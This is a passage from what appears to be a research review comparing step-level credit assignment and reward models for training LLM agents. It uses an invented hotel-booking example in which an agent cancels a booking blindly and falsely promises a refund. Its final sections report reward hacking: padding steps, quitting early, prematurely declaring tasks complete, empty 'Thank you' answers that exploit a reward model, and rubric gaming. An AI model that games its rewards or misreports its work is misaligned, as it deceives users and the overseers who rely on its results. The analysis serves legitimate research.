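Beam search with the explicit model raised the overall average further, to 63.3. Best-of-5 selection with the same reward model raised the average of a much stronger agent, LLaMA-3-70B, from 62.4 to 74.9.

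Values for individual steps seem to be a better training signal than outcomes alone here, and the advantage doesn't depend entirely on having more data, since an explicit model trained on only about 4,000 states still averaged 57.6. The result is much weaker for tool use, where the prompted judge did about as well as the explicit model, scoring one point higher on ToolQuery and two lower on ToolOperation. This judge was also a small model by current standards.

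All three reward models did worse on Pddl than a single attempt with greedy decoding, in which the agent always writes its most likely next token. The five candidates they selected from were sampled randomly and may have been worse on average. Without a random-choice baseline like the one Wang and colleagues used, we can't tell whether poor selection or poor candidates caused the worse results. As the number of candidates on Pddl grew from 8 to 128, the explicit model kept improving and the implicit model eventually got worse. The prompted judge gained little, partly because long inputs exceeded its limit and were cut off.

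The explicit method also needs an environment that researchers can reset to an earlier state. Peng, Wang and colleagues point out that live websites can't be copied or reset at will, so they build their training pairs from recorded demonstrations instead.

### Good selection without finding the mistake

In best-of-n selection, as with benchmark pairs, a reward model can choose Run B over Run A without detecting the cancellation, so best-of-n results are only indirect evidence about credit assignment.

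A reward model may need little information about a run to score well. When Xia and colleagues retrained the explicit model without the outputs that the environment returned to the agent, its average barely changed, from 61.5 to 61.2. When they also removed the agent's written reasoning, leaving mainly its actions, the average was still 58.3. Such a model can select runs fairly well, but in the hotel task its input wouldn't include the booking's refund rule.

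Step-by-step search is a closer test because the reward model compares actions from the same point, and the better action is the one with the higher advantage. But the final success rate combines all of those choices, so thirteen more completed tasks could mean that the reward model prevented a few disastrous actions or made many small improvements.

A more direct test would use the reward model to identify the step that ruined a failed run, then restart the agent only from just before that step. With the invented figures for Run A, the agent would succeed in 70% of restarts if the reward model identified the cancellation, but in only 5% if it identified the false promise.

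## Training experiments on credit assignment in long episodes

If training penalizes an agent for a step that didn't cause the failure, the agent will take that step less often and keep making the real mistake. Four studies published between July and October 2026 trained agents with some form of step credit and compared them with ordinary GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. All four report gains, but most of their comparisons change the kind of label as well as which steps get credit.

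### Tracing rubric verdicts to steps

In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps in which an agent writes code to do tasks such as approving payment requests. Before training, attempts at the test tasks averaged about 19 turns, with a limit of 50. All of the reward came from rubrics that a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, wrote during training. The training never used AppWorld's own checks of whether a task was complete.

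For each task, the agent makes six attempts. The judge proposes criteria from the task instruction, then reads each attempt and adds criteria for the subgoals and mistakes it finds there. It merges these into one rubric for all six attempts, marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and names the steps responsible for each verdict. The method then drops every criterion that no attempt failed, because such a criterion can't separate good attempts from bad ones. With p passes and f failures left, an attempt's reward is

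reward = (p − f) / (p + f)

GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage A per attempt, and DRACO divides that advantage among the steps:

quality of step j: Q_j = passed criteria that cite step j / all criteria that cite step j

weight of step j: w_j = Q_j if A ≥ 0, or 1 − Q_j if A < 0

advantage of each token in step j = A × N × w_j / (n_j × sum of all weights)

Here n_j is the number of tokens in step j and N is the total across all steps. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The advantages sum to A × N over all tokens, as in GRPO, and no step's advantage has the opposite sign to that of the whole attempt. A step's share depends on its weight, not its length, so an agent can't get more credit for a good step by making it longer.

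### DRACO's rule on the hotel runs

Suppose a group contains the four hotel runs described so far. Run A cancels without checking the refund rule and promises a refund, Run B does everything right, Run C also cancels without checking but admits it, and Run D checks the rule but never books a new hotel. All four find the existing booking, so the method drops that criterion. The three remaining criteria are booking the new hotel, cancelling only if refundable, and closing with an accurate message.

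Run A passes one criterion and fails two, for a reward of −0.33. Run B gets 1, and Runs C and D get 0.33 each. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47, so Run A has an advantage of −1.41. If the judge traces each verdict to the obvious steps, and all steps are equally long, the result for Run A is:

| Step of Run A | Verdict that cites it | Quality | Weight | GRPO | DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
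| 1. Finds the booking | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| 2. Searches with the wrong dates | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| 3. Searches with the right dates | New hotel booked: pass | 1 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 4. Cancels without checking | Cancellation: fail | 0 | 1 | −1.41 | −2.83 |
| 5. Books the new hotel | New hotel booked: pass | 1 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 6. Promises a refund | Honest message: fail | 0 | 1 | −1.41 | −2.83 |

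This is clearly better than GRPO, because the cancellation gets twice the blame it got under GRPO and the two steps that led to the new booking get none. But the false promise gets as much blame as the cancellation, even though the cancellation lowered the agent's chance of success by 0.65 and the promise lowered it by only 0.05. This happens because the rule counts failed criteria without measuring how much damage each step did.

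Finding the booking also still loses reward, because the only criterion that would have credited it is gone. Run C's blind cancellation is neither rewarded nor penalized, because its reward equals the group's average and its advantage is zero.

A smaller group would cause a more serious problem. Runs A and B both pass the criterion about the new hotel, so if they were the only runs in the group, DRACO would drop that criterion too. Run A would then fail every remaining criterion. Steps 4 and 6 would have a quality of 0, the uncited steps would get the same score, and all six steps would be blamed equally. DRACO can distinguish between steps only if an attempt passes some of the remaining criteria and fails others. Run B passes all of its criteria in either group, so looking up the refund rule never earns more credit than its other steps.

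Averaged over training, 48% of attempts had no mix of verdicts for DRACO to use. With a fixed rubric of 21 general criteria, written once before training, the figure was 76%. It reached 92% in the last quarter of training, when the agent passed almost every criterion.

### How much of DRACO's gain comes from step credit

Gandhi and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B with each combination of rubric type and step credit, using roughly 9,600 attempts at 90 training tasks for each combination. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over the last three saved versions of each agent. The last column gives results on customer-service tasks in banking, on which the agent was not trained.

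| Reward in training | Step credit | AppWorld, normal (168 tasks) | AppWorld, challenge (417) | τ-bench banking (97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Outcome, from AppWorld's checks | No | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | No | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric | Yes | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Task-specific rubric | No | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Task-specific rubric (full DRACO) | Yes | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

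DRACO's headline gain of 15.9 points is relative to an untrained agent. Most of this gain doesn't depend on step credit, since training with task-specific rubrics but no step credit gains 12.7 points. Training with random rewards also raised the agent's score, to 74.0%, but this rise may be noise because the untrained agent's score varied between evaluations with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

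Step credit itself added 3.2 points on the normal test set, or about five tasks out of 168. It added 2.2 points on the challenge set, which includes unfamiliar apps, and 0.7 in banking. With the fixed rubric, step credit added 0.8 points on the normal set but lowered scores by 1.1 points on the challenge set and 0.7 in banking. This fits the explanation that general criteria soon stop producing mixed verdicts, leaving step credit nothing to distribute. Of the criteria in the task-specific rubrics, 84% applied to a single training task. One required the agent to check that it had the funds before approving a payment.

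On the normal set, step credit raised completion by 7.2 points on medium tasks but only 2.0 on hard ones. AppWorld also groups related tasks into scenarios, and the share of hard scenarios that the agent completed in full fell from 55.0% to 51.9%. If credit assignment matters most in long episodes, one would expect hard tasks to benefit more, although hard tasks aren't necessarily long.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 3.2 points. Each setting was trained once, and the repeated evaluations don't show how much a second training run would differ. The ablation also changes more than how credit is assigned. Gandhi and colleagues describe the update as identical to GRPO when verdicts are unanimous, but their formula still gives each step an equal share whatever its length. In their example, two equally good steps of two and four tokens get 1.50 and 0.75 per token, where GRPO would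 give every token 1. The step-credit setting therefore weights long steps differently even when all steps in an attempt get the same verdict. A version with equal weights for all steps would separate the two effects, but it isn't among the four settings.

The study doesn't directly test whether the judge attributes failures to the right steps. The researchers acknowledge that a method can credit the wrong steps and still improve an agent. The median cited step is also cited by only one criterion, so a single wrong verdict can change its quality from 1 to 0.

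### When the agent is its own judge

Gandhi and colleagues also had the agent's own model write and apply the rubrics. The resulting agent completed 81.1% of the normal tasks, four percentage points below the version that used GPT-5.4 and about the same as with outcome training.

The gap probably comes more from writing criteria than from applying them. In a separate test, the agent's model applied GPT-5.4's criteria to the training attempts, and its verdicts matched GPT-5.4's 89.4% of the time. A judge that passed everything would have matched 72.0% of the time. Most of the model's mistakes were too lenient, and it passed 30% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked as failed.

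When the smaller model had to propose criteria, it reproduced only 21% of GPT-5.4's. The gap is smaller than that figure suggests, because GPT-5.4 reproduced only 43% of its own criteria when it worked from a different attempt at the same task. But the smaller model also kept too many criteria when merging, 15 per group against 6, and the extra ones were usually criteria that every attempt passed. RuVerBench would not detect this weakness because it gives judges finished criteria.

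### Fixed rules for every action

DRACO waits until an attempt is over and then works out which steps a criterion concerns. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, instead apply a rubric to every action as it happens. They use fifteen yes-or-no rules for each type of task, in three groups of five:

- Evidence rules give credit for revealing relevant information, such as a product's attributes.
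- Execution rules give credit for completing a required operation or subgoal.
- Invalidity rules take credit away for malformed, rejected or pointlessly repeated actions.

A language model writes the rules once, before training. Ordinary software then checks the environment's output against these rules, so training doesn't require a judge. The reward also includes the final outcome.

Each group of rules has a fixed budget, which it divides equally among its members. TRCA adds up the credit in two ways. One counts a rule whenever an action satisfies it, and the other counts only the first time in the attempt and leaves out the invalidity rules:

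step reward = 0.2 × credit for every time + 0.8 × credit for the first time only

If the evidence group has a budget of 1, an action that satisfies one of its five rules for the first time earns 0.20, and an action that satisfies the same rule again earns 0.04. To get from rewards to advantages, TRCA adds up everything the agent earns from a step onwards, including the final outcome, and compares this sum with the sums for other actions taken in a similar situation:

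step advantage = (sum from this step onwards − group mean) / group standard deviation

The final advantage is this number plus the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

In the hotel task, evidence rules would reward looking up the refund rule, which is what a developer wants. The blind cancellation is harder to catch because the booking system accepts it, and an execution rule might count it as a completed operation. Only a rule that treated refundability as a precondition for cancelling would penalise it.

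Zhang and colleagues argue that step rewards matter most early in training, when an agent almost always fails. In their sample of attempts by a small model, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success, so those groups would have given GRPO no training signal. They also report that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts carried a useful signal. That figure is generous, because it counts every action the environment could execute, whether or not it helped.

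The method was tested on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated shop, with three training runs per setting. The table gives success rates for agents built on two sizes of Qwen2.5. GiGPO and GraphGPO also assign credit to steps, but using only final outcomes.

| Method | Credit on steps | Labels besides the outcome | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
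|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | None | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | Yes | None | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GraphGPO | Yes | None | 91.7 | 93.3 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| TRCA | Yes | Fixed rules | 92.0 | 94.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |

TRCA beats GRPO by 7 to 14 points, but GraphGPO gets most of that gain without any rules. TRCA leads GraphGPO by 0.3 and 1.2 points on ALFWorld, which is within the variation between training runs, and by about three points on WebShop. On WebShop, the execution rules reward choosing options that fit the user's request, and the shop's own score also measures how well the purchase fits the request. Part of the gain there could therefore come from rewarding the agent, before it buys, for something the final score also measures.

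TRCA also learned faster than GRPO. On ALFWorld tasks with two objects, it reached 69.2% after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400.

The TRCA ablations show that both ways of counting contribute. Rewarding only the first time a rule is satisfied lowered the smaller agent's success on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%. The ablations don't isolate the effect of where credit is placed, because every version of TRCA puts it on steps.

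### Step verdicts on a desktop

The subgoal-based judge that Shang and colleagues tested on CUARewardBench can also supply rewards. It multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

process reward of a step = action score × score of its subgoal

The training algorithm standardises these rewards over all the steps in all eight attempts at a task, and adds them to the outcome advantage:

advantage of a step = outcome advantage + 0.5 × standardised process reward

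This training uses step verdicts from a prompted 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no human step labels. OSWorld's own scripts still check the outcome.

Multiplying the scores can deny a good action credit because its subgoal scored badly. In Run A, suppose the judge treats steps 4 to 6 as one subgoal, "replace the booking". If the judge marks that subgoal as failed, the subgoal scores 0, and so do all three steps, including the good booking at step 5. If the judge marks it as partly complete, the subgoal scores 0.4. The new booking can then earn up to 0.4, while the cancellation still earns 0 because it is a harmful action.

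Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that operates computers, on tasks in a web browser, a spreadsheet and a presentation program, with at most 30 steps per attempt. The table gives average success over three runs. SeekJudge is Wan and colleagues' step judge, used with the same advantage formula.

| Training | Browser | Presentations | Spreadsheet | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
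| None | 28.2 | 32.1 | 7.6 | 22.6 |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 37.0 | 41.6 | 12.8 | 30.4 |
| Outcome and SeekJudge | 38.3 | 41.1 | 14.9 | 31.4 |
| Outcome and Shang and colleagues' judge | 43.4 | 43.3 | 17.0 | 34.5 |

The study also reports single-run results, in which step verdicts added 4.9 points over GRPO. The single run scores higher than the three-run average for every method and every program, so it looks like the best of the three. The averages are more reliable, and they show a gain of 4.1 points. The published percentages are consistent with a total of about 140 tasks, so that gain amounts to about six tasks.

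Two features of this comparison make it hard to attribute the gain to better placement of credit. Outcome-only training provides no signal when all eight attempts fail, which must happen often with an agent that starts at 7.6% on spreadsheets, but step verdicts still differ between those attempts. The algorithm also standardises over all eight attempts together, so an attempt with many good steps gets more credit as a whole. Giving each attempt the average of its step scores, spread evenly over its steps, would have shown how much the placement mattered. The study's ablations test the judge's accuracy on a benchmark and don't retrain the agent.

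The comparison with SeekJudge is narrower because only the judge changes. Both judges use the same 27-billion-parameter model. They scored 39.9 and 36.3 at finding errors on CUAStepBench, and the agent trained with the higher-scoring judge also performed better. That judge found more of the errors (57% against 31%) but raised more false alarms. One pair of judges isn't enough to establish that finding more errors is generally worth the extra false alarms.

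### Step rewards learned from preferences

DPO's implicit reward can also turn preferences between whole runs into a reward for each step. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the step's probability after training on the pairs to its probability before.

Suppose that, after step 3 of the hotel task, the original agent cancels blindly half the time and looks up the refund rule the other half. Training on many pairs then changes these probabilities to 10% and 90%. With β = 1, the blind cancellation gets a reward of log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 and the lookup gets log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59. Steps that are equally common in preferred and rejected runs keep their old probabilities and get about 0. The developer can then standardise these rewards and add them to the outcome advantage, much as Shang and colleagues do with their verdicts.

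This depends on having many pairs, because with only Runs A and B, the new booking would get a negative reward along with the cancellation. The pairs also need to contain information that the outcome doesn't. It is convenient to form pairs by ranking a successful run above a failed one, but the implicit rewards then just redistribute the outcome and contain no human or AI judgement about which run was better.

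None of the four training studies includes an agent trained this way, so the evidence for preferences is weaker. In Xia and colleagues' selection experiments, implicit step scores did worse than explicit estimates of each state's value. Those experiments used the scores only to choose among finished attempts, and the implicit model learned from single outcomes instead of pairs.

### Credit without rubrics, preferences or step labels

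A step reward computed without judging the agent's behaviour is a natural control for all of these methods. If it works as well as a judge's step labels, those labels aren't contributing much.

TRACE, from Tao and colleagues, rewards tool calls that make the known answer easier for a frozen model to predict. It defines a gap as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with its sign reversed, plus 0.1. A tool call's progress is

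progress = log(gap before the call / gap after it)

Halving the gap always earns log 2, or about 0.69, whether the agent is far from the answer or close to it. Each call then receives a weighted average of its own progress and that of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Suppose a search lowers the gap from 2.0 to 1.8, opening a page lowers it to 0.4, and later calls change nothing. Progress is 0.11 for the search and 1.50 for opening the page. After averaging, the search gets 0.54 and opening the page gets 0.62, so the search receives some credit for the progress it made possible.

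Calls near the end also receive part of the outcome advantage. The total for a tool call is

advantage = outcome advantage + 0.2 × turn credit

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on artificial research questions that require evidence from several documents. Each training episode allowed up to 60 tool calls, the highest limit in the four studies. All the trained versions used the same data, tools and outcome reward. The averages cover BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, and three tests on the open web.

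| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | Average of four tests, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Average of four tests, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

The gain over GRPO averages 4.5 points for the smaller model and 5.6 for the larger one. An ablation on the smaller model nearly isolates the placement of credit. It keeps the same measure of progress and changes how many later calls share it, although wider sharing also gives more calls a portion of the final outcome. Scores on BrowseComp-Plus were 30.0 with no progress credit, 34.7 and 35.6 with moderate sharing, and 28.9 with the widest, so progress credit did not help when too many calls shared it. Each result comes from one training run, but the drop from 35.6 to 28.9 is large compared with the other effects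 in these studies.

Tao and colleagues doubt that TRACE would suit a coding agent whose correct output is a change to several files.

TRCA borrows its comparison of similar situations from GiGPO, which needs even less. GiGPO finds states that several attempts share and compares what happened after each action taken there. Suppose all four runs in the hotel task reach the same list of hotels at step 3. Only Run B succeeds, so the returns from that point are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Run B's refund lookup gets +1.73 and the other three actions get −0.58 each. Run D also looks up the refund rule, so the lookup averages +0.58 over the two runs, while the blind cancellation averages −0.58. With more attempts, these averages would approach the advantages a developer wants.

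This method needs no extra attempts, but it depends on states repeating. An attempt that never returns to a shared state gets only its ordinary GRPO credit. That may explain why GiGPO did well on ALFWorld, a small simulated house, but scored below GRPO on all four research tests at both model sizes. It also trails GRPO on WebShop in Zhang and colleagues' results. At least some of their baseline figures probably come from earlier publications, because one baseline in their search experiments has scores for only three of seven datasets. Small differences in setup could therefore affect how the methods rank.

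VinePPO takes the most direct route, which is to measure the value of each state by starting new attempts from it. If V is the share of these attempts that succeed, then

advantage of a step = V after the step − V before it

This is the calculation behind the hotel figures, and it would give the cancellation its −0.65. It needs an environment that can return to any earlier state, and it is expensive. If an attempt has T steps, and K new attempts start from each intermediate point and run to the usual end, they add K × (T − 1) / 2 times the original number of steps:

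| Steps in the attempt | Extra steps with K = 8, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 6 | 20 |
| 20 | 76 |
| 60 | 236 |

Eight new attempts also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 0.18. For long episodes, VinePPO's approach is more useful for checking a method that uses less compute on a sample of runs than for training.

### Labelled signals at equal cost

GRPO can also use extra computing power by sampling more attempts. A fair test of a labelled signal would therefore give the unlabelled baseline as much extra computing power as producing the labels takes.

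TRCA comes closest. All the group-based methods in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments used eight attempts per task, and checking TRCA's fifteen rules with ordinary software takes very little computation. Under these conditions, TRCA's labelled signal tied with the best unlabelled one on ALFWorld and led by about three points on WebShop. On seven sets of search questions, TRCA averaged 45.4 against GiGPO's 42.1 with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 48.4 against 47.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one. It also beat IGPO, which rewards information gain much as TRACE does, by 8.2 points with the smaller model and 1.7 with the larger.

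However, those search results provide little evidence about long episodes. One of the seven sets is HotpotQA, and Tao and colleagues built new training questions because agents can solve many questions of that kind with one search and one opened page. On their longer tasks, the information-gain approach performed best and GiGPO performed worst among the trained agents. None of these experiments compared TRCA and TRACE on the same long research tasks.

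DRACO cost far more than the outcome training it was compared with. Judging about 9,600 attempts with GPT-5.4 cost $1,607, or about 17 cents each, while generating an attempt costs 5 or 6 cents at the prices Gandhi and colleagues use. Ignoring the cost of updating the model, outcome training could have sampled about four times as many attempts for the same money. It's unknown whether that would have closed the 5.3-point gap, since there were only 90 training tasks to sample from. Many developers can't use outcome training anyway, because their tasks have no automatic check and the rubric is the only reward available.

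Gandhi and colleagues also compare DRACO with SALT, a method that finds shared structure in several attempts and uses it to distribute the outcome reward over steps. With Qwen2.5-32B as the agent, SALT completed 66.2% of the normal AppWorld tasks and DRACO 62.9%. On the challenge set, SALT completed 36.8% and DRACO 34.0%. This is the only comparison on AppWorld between step credit with rubrics (DRACO) and step credit from outcomes alone (SALT), but the SALT results come from its own publication, so the training setups may differ.

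In the desktop experiments, a 27-billion-parameter judge reads every attempt by a 7-billion-parameter agent in several passes. The outcome baseline requires no comparable computation. The agent may also learn things from the larger model's judgements that it would not learn from more attempts of its own, so part of the 4.1-point gain could come from the judge being a stronger model.

### Separating the label from the placement of credit

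A training signal comes from a source, such as a rubric or an outcome check, and is applied to the whole attempt or to particular steps. The comparisons below vary in how well they change one of these while keeping the other fixed. Paired figures are for the smaller and larger model, in that order, unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Comparison | What changes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
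| Rubric against outcome, neither with step credit (Gandhi and colleagues) | Label | +1.1 with the fixed rubric, +2.1 with task-specific ones |
| Step credit against none, task-specific rubrics (Gandhi and colleagues) | Placement, and the weight of long steps | +3.2 |
| GiGPO against GRPO, research tasks (Tao and colleagues) | Placement | −3.0, −2.8 |
| Moderate against widest sharing of progress (Tao and colleagues) | Mostly placement | +6.7 |
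| TRCA against GiGPO, ALFWorld (Zhang and colleagues) | Mostly label | +5.3, +3.7 |
| Two step judges, same formula (Shang and colleagues) | Quality of the label | +3.1 |
| TRACE against GRPO (Tao and colleagues) | Both | +4.5, +5.6 |
| Step verdicts against outcome only (Shang and colleagues) | Both | +4.1 |

The points come from different tests, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. But even within one study, assigning credit to individual steps can help or hurt. Using GiGPO to assign credit for an outcome to individual steps made research agents worse, while crediting measured progress to the right calls made them better. Step credit seems to help only when the signal contains reliable information about individual steps. DRACO's results also suggest this, since its step credit helped little with a rubric whose general criteria the agent soon passed.

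The label effect is also smaller than the headline results suggest. When every step still got the same advantage, replacing AppWorld's outcome checks with GPT-5.4's task-specific rubrics raised the score by about two points on the normal test set and lowered it by 0.6 on the challenge set. Rubrics are valuable there mainly because they can replace a missing outcome check and their verdicts can be tied to specific steps.

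The DRACO experiments don't include a run that calculates each attempt's advantage from AppWorld's own checks and uses the judge only to divide it among the steps. If such a run matched the full method's 85.3%, the rubric's verdicts would matter for locating mistakes but not for scoring the attempt. Researchers could also shuffle the judge's citations among the steps and train again. If the agent did just as well, the gain would not have depended on identifying the right steps.

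## How a trained agent can exploit each signal

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still be a poor target for training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model for mathematics. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a written solution, it scored an F1 of 57.5, against a previous best of 56.5. But when they trained language models on its scores alone, the models eventually learned to answer problems with "Thank you" or with nothing, which the reward model scored highly.

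*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score from a judge as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise tends to average out over many attempts. A bias favours the same behaviour every time, so training makes that behaviour more common.

Suppose a judge passes every hotel run that ends with a confident promise of a refund, and judges all other runs correctly. If 2% of the runs in a benchmark are failures with such an ending, the judge is 98% accurate. If training raises the share of these failures to 60% of the agent's runs, the same judge is 40% accurate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) makes the general point that good predictions on the original data don't guarantee good predictions on an optimised model's outputs.

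### Step labels reward padding or quitting

To train on step labels, a developer has to combine them somehow. The table compares three simple ways on variants of the hotel task, assuming that each extra lookup counts as progress:

| Run | Sum of labels | Share of good steps | Lowest label | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run B | +5 | 83% | 0 | Yes |
| Run A | +1 | 50% | −1 | No |
| Run A with eight harmless lookups before the cancellation | +9 | 79% | −1 | No |
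| Finds the booking, then stops | +1 | 100% | +1 | No |

The padded run ranks first by the sum. The run that stops after one step ranks first by both the share and the lowest label, although the lowest label at least doesn't reward padding.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes padding in a video-editing agent. A judge gave the agent a process reward for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the result. After 30 training updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent spent so many turns on these habits that 44.1% of its attempts hit the limit before they finished, compared with 0.3% with outcome rewards alone. The remedy was to reduce the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, so that it guided the agent early on and only outcomes counted afterward.

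Another remedy is to reward steps only when the result is right. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a reward model that can search for evidence, and rewards the model's tool use only if its final judgement is correct. The model searched too much without that condition, and too little when trained on outcome rewards alone. In the hotel task, this rule would give no reward for the eight lookups, because the run fails. But it could still reward needless lookups in a successful run.

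An agent can raise its share of correct steps by giving up early. In AgentProcessBench, Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a fairly high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues attribute this to its habit of quitting hard tasks before it could make more mistakes. It hadn't been trained on step labels, so this isn't exploitation, but a reward based on the share of correct steps would encourage the habit.

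During training, agents have learned to stop tasks too early, though from other rewards. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a screen-navigation agent whose reward depended mainly on its last turn. The agent began to declare tasks complete too soon, and its reward rose quickly as its outputs got shorter. Giving it a less varied set of actions stopped this. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that could revise an image over several rounds. A new reward scheme, which included a bonus for stopping on a correct image, made stopping worthwhile at 50% confidence rather than only near certainty. Accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and 112 of the 116 final failures were wrong images that the model had declared finished. A penalty for stopping on a wrong image, with no bonus, worked better.

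Even rewarding the share of good steps can encourage padding, because extra easy steps dilute any mistakes in the run, as the third row of the hotel table shows. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports two exploits in mathematics training. Under some reward schemes, models split simple operations into many small steps, which raises the share of correct steps. Under another, they put the whole solution into a single step, because one correct step out of one gives a perfect score.

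### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng and colleagues blame the usual way of adding up step rewards. If r_t is the reward for step t of n, the standard return from that step is

sum form: G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + … + γ^(n−t) r_n

They replace it with the lowest reward still to come. If step w has the lowest reward in the run, then

minimum form: G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

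The table applies both to Run A, with invented scores and γ = 1, before the algorithm subtracts any baseline:

| Step of Run A | Score | Sum form | Minimum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the booking | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2. Searches with the wrong dates | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 3. Searches with the right dates | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 4. Cancels without checking | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 5. Books the new hotel | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
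| 6. Promises a refund | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the agent adds eight lookups worth 0.7 each before the cancellation, the sum at step 1 rises from 0.9 to 6.5, but the minimum stays at −0.9.

The minimum form protects against padding but assigns credit crudely. It penalizes the first three steps as much as the cancellation and doesn't penalize the false promise at all. In Run B, the search with the wrong dates would probably have the lowest score, so looking up the refund rule would get 0 even though it saved the run. In training, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version that weights each reward by exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1. This changes little for Run A, since the false promise's own reward becomes about −0.01.

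They tested both forms on mathematics problems. With the sum, training collapsed after 25 steps, and by step 80 the average score on five tests was around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. The models had learned to write introductory thinking, which scored well, without solving the problem. With the minimum, the best saved version of the same model reached 49.3, close to the 48.3 from training on correct answers alone, and training took about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

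Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain comes from one small test, AMC23. Without AMC23, the average is 46.0 with both signals, 45.4 with process rewards alone and 45.3 with correct answers alone. But combining the signals also gave the best result on two other base models, by 2 to 3 points.

The minimum form delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. The "Thank you" answers appeared at about step 270, and the problem occurred in every experiment that used process rewards alone. The reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it can't detect that a polite opening is the whole answer. Checking against known answers helped because an empty solution fails that check. But in one run with doubled process rewards, the trained model produced long, repetitive answers that the check accepted, and training collapsed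 within five updates.

An agent's tool calls bring in new information and may be irreversible, so these results may not carry over to tool use. DRACO (Gandhi et al.) avoids padding differently, by not letting step credit reverse the sign of an attempt's advantage.

### Meeting the wording of a rubric

With rubrics, an agent can gain reward when the judge passes criteria it hasn't met, or it can meet every criterion and still do the job badly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using answers to medical and science questions instead of agent runs. They trained the same model with either a weak or a strong judge, and a panel of three leading models checked the results against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they calculated how many of the criteria the training judge had just begun to pass were rejected by all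 three panel members, weighted by importance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New passes rejected, medical | New passes rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Despite an agreement of 83%, about two-thirds of the new medical passes were wrong by the panel's standard by the end of training. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

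The most common mistake, in a third of cases, was passing an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The best judges of coding agents in RuVerBench make similar mistakes. If a hotel criterion required the agent to look up the refund rule and follow it, an agent trained with such a judge could learn to look up the rule and then break it by cancelling the booking.

A stronger judge doesn't fix a rubric that leaves things out. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% concerned errors or things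 to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between this imbalance and the declines is only a correlation, and they trained each setting once. The imbalance is still a plausible explanation, because listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

One remedy is to vary the rubric during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt so that their scores remain comparable. They trained on similar questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak for the model trained on the full rubric and 16.4 points for the model trained with half the criteria removed.

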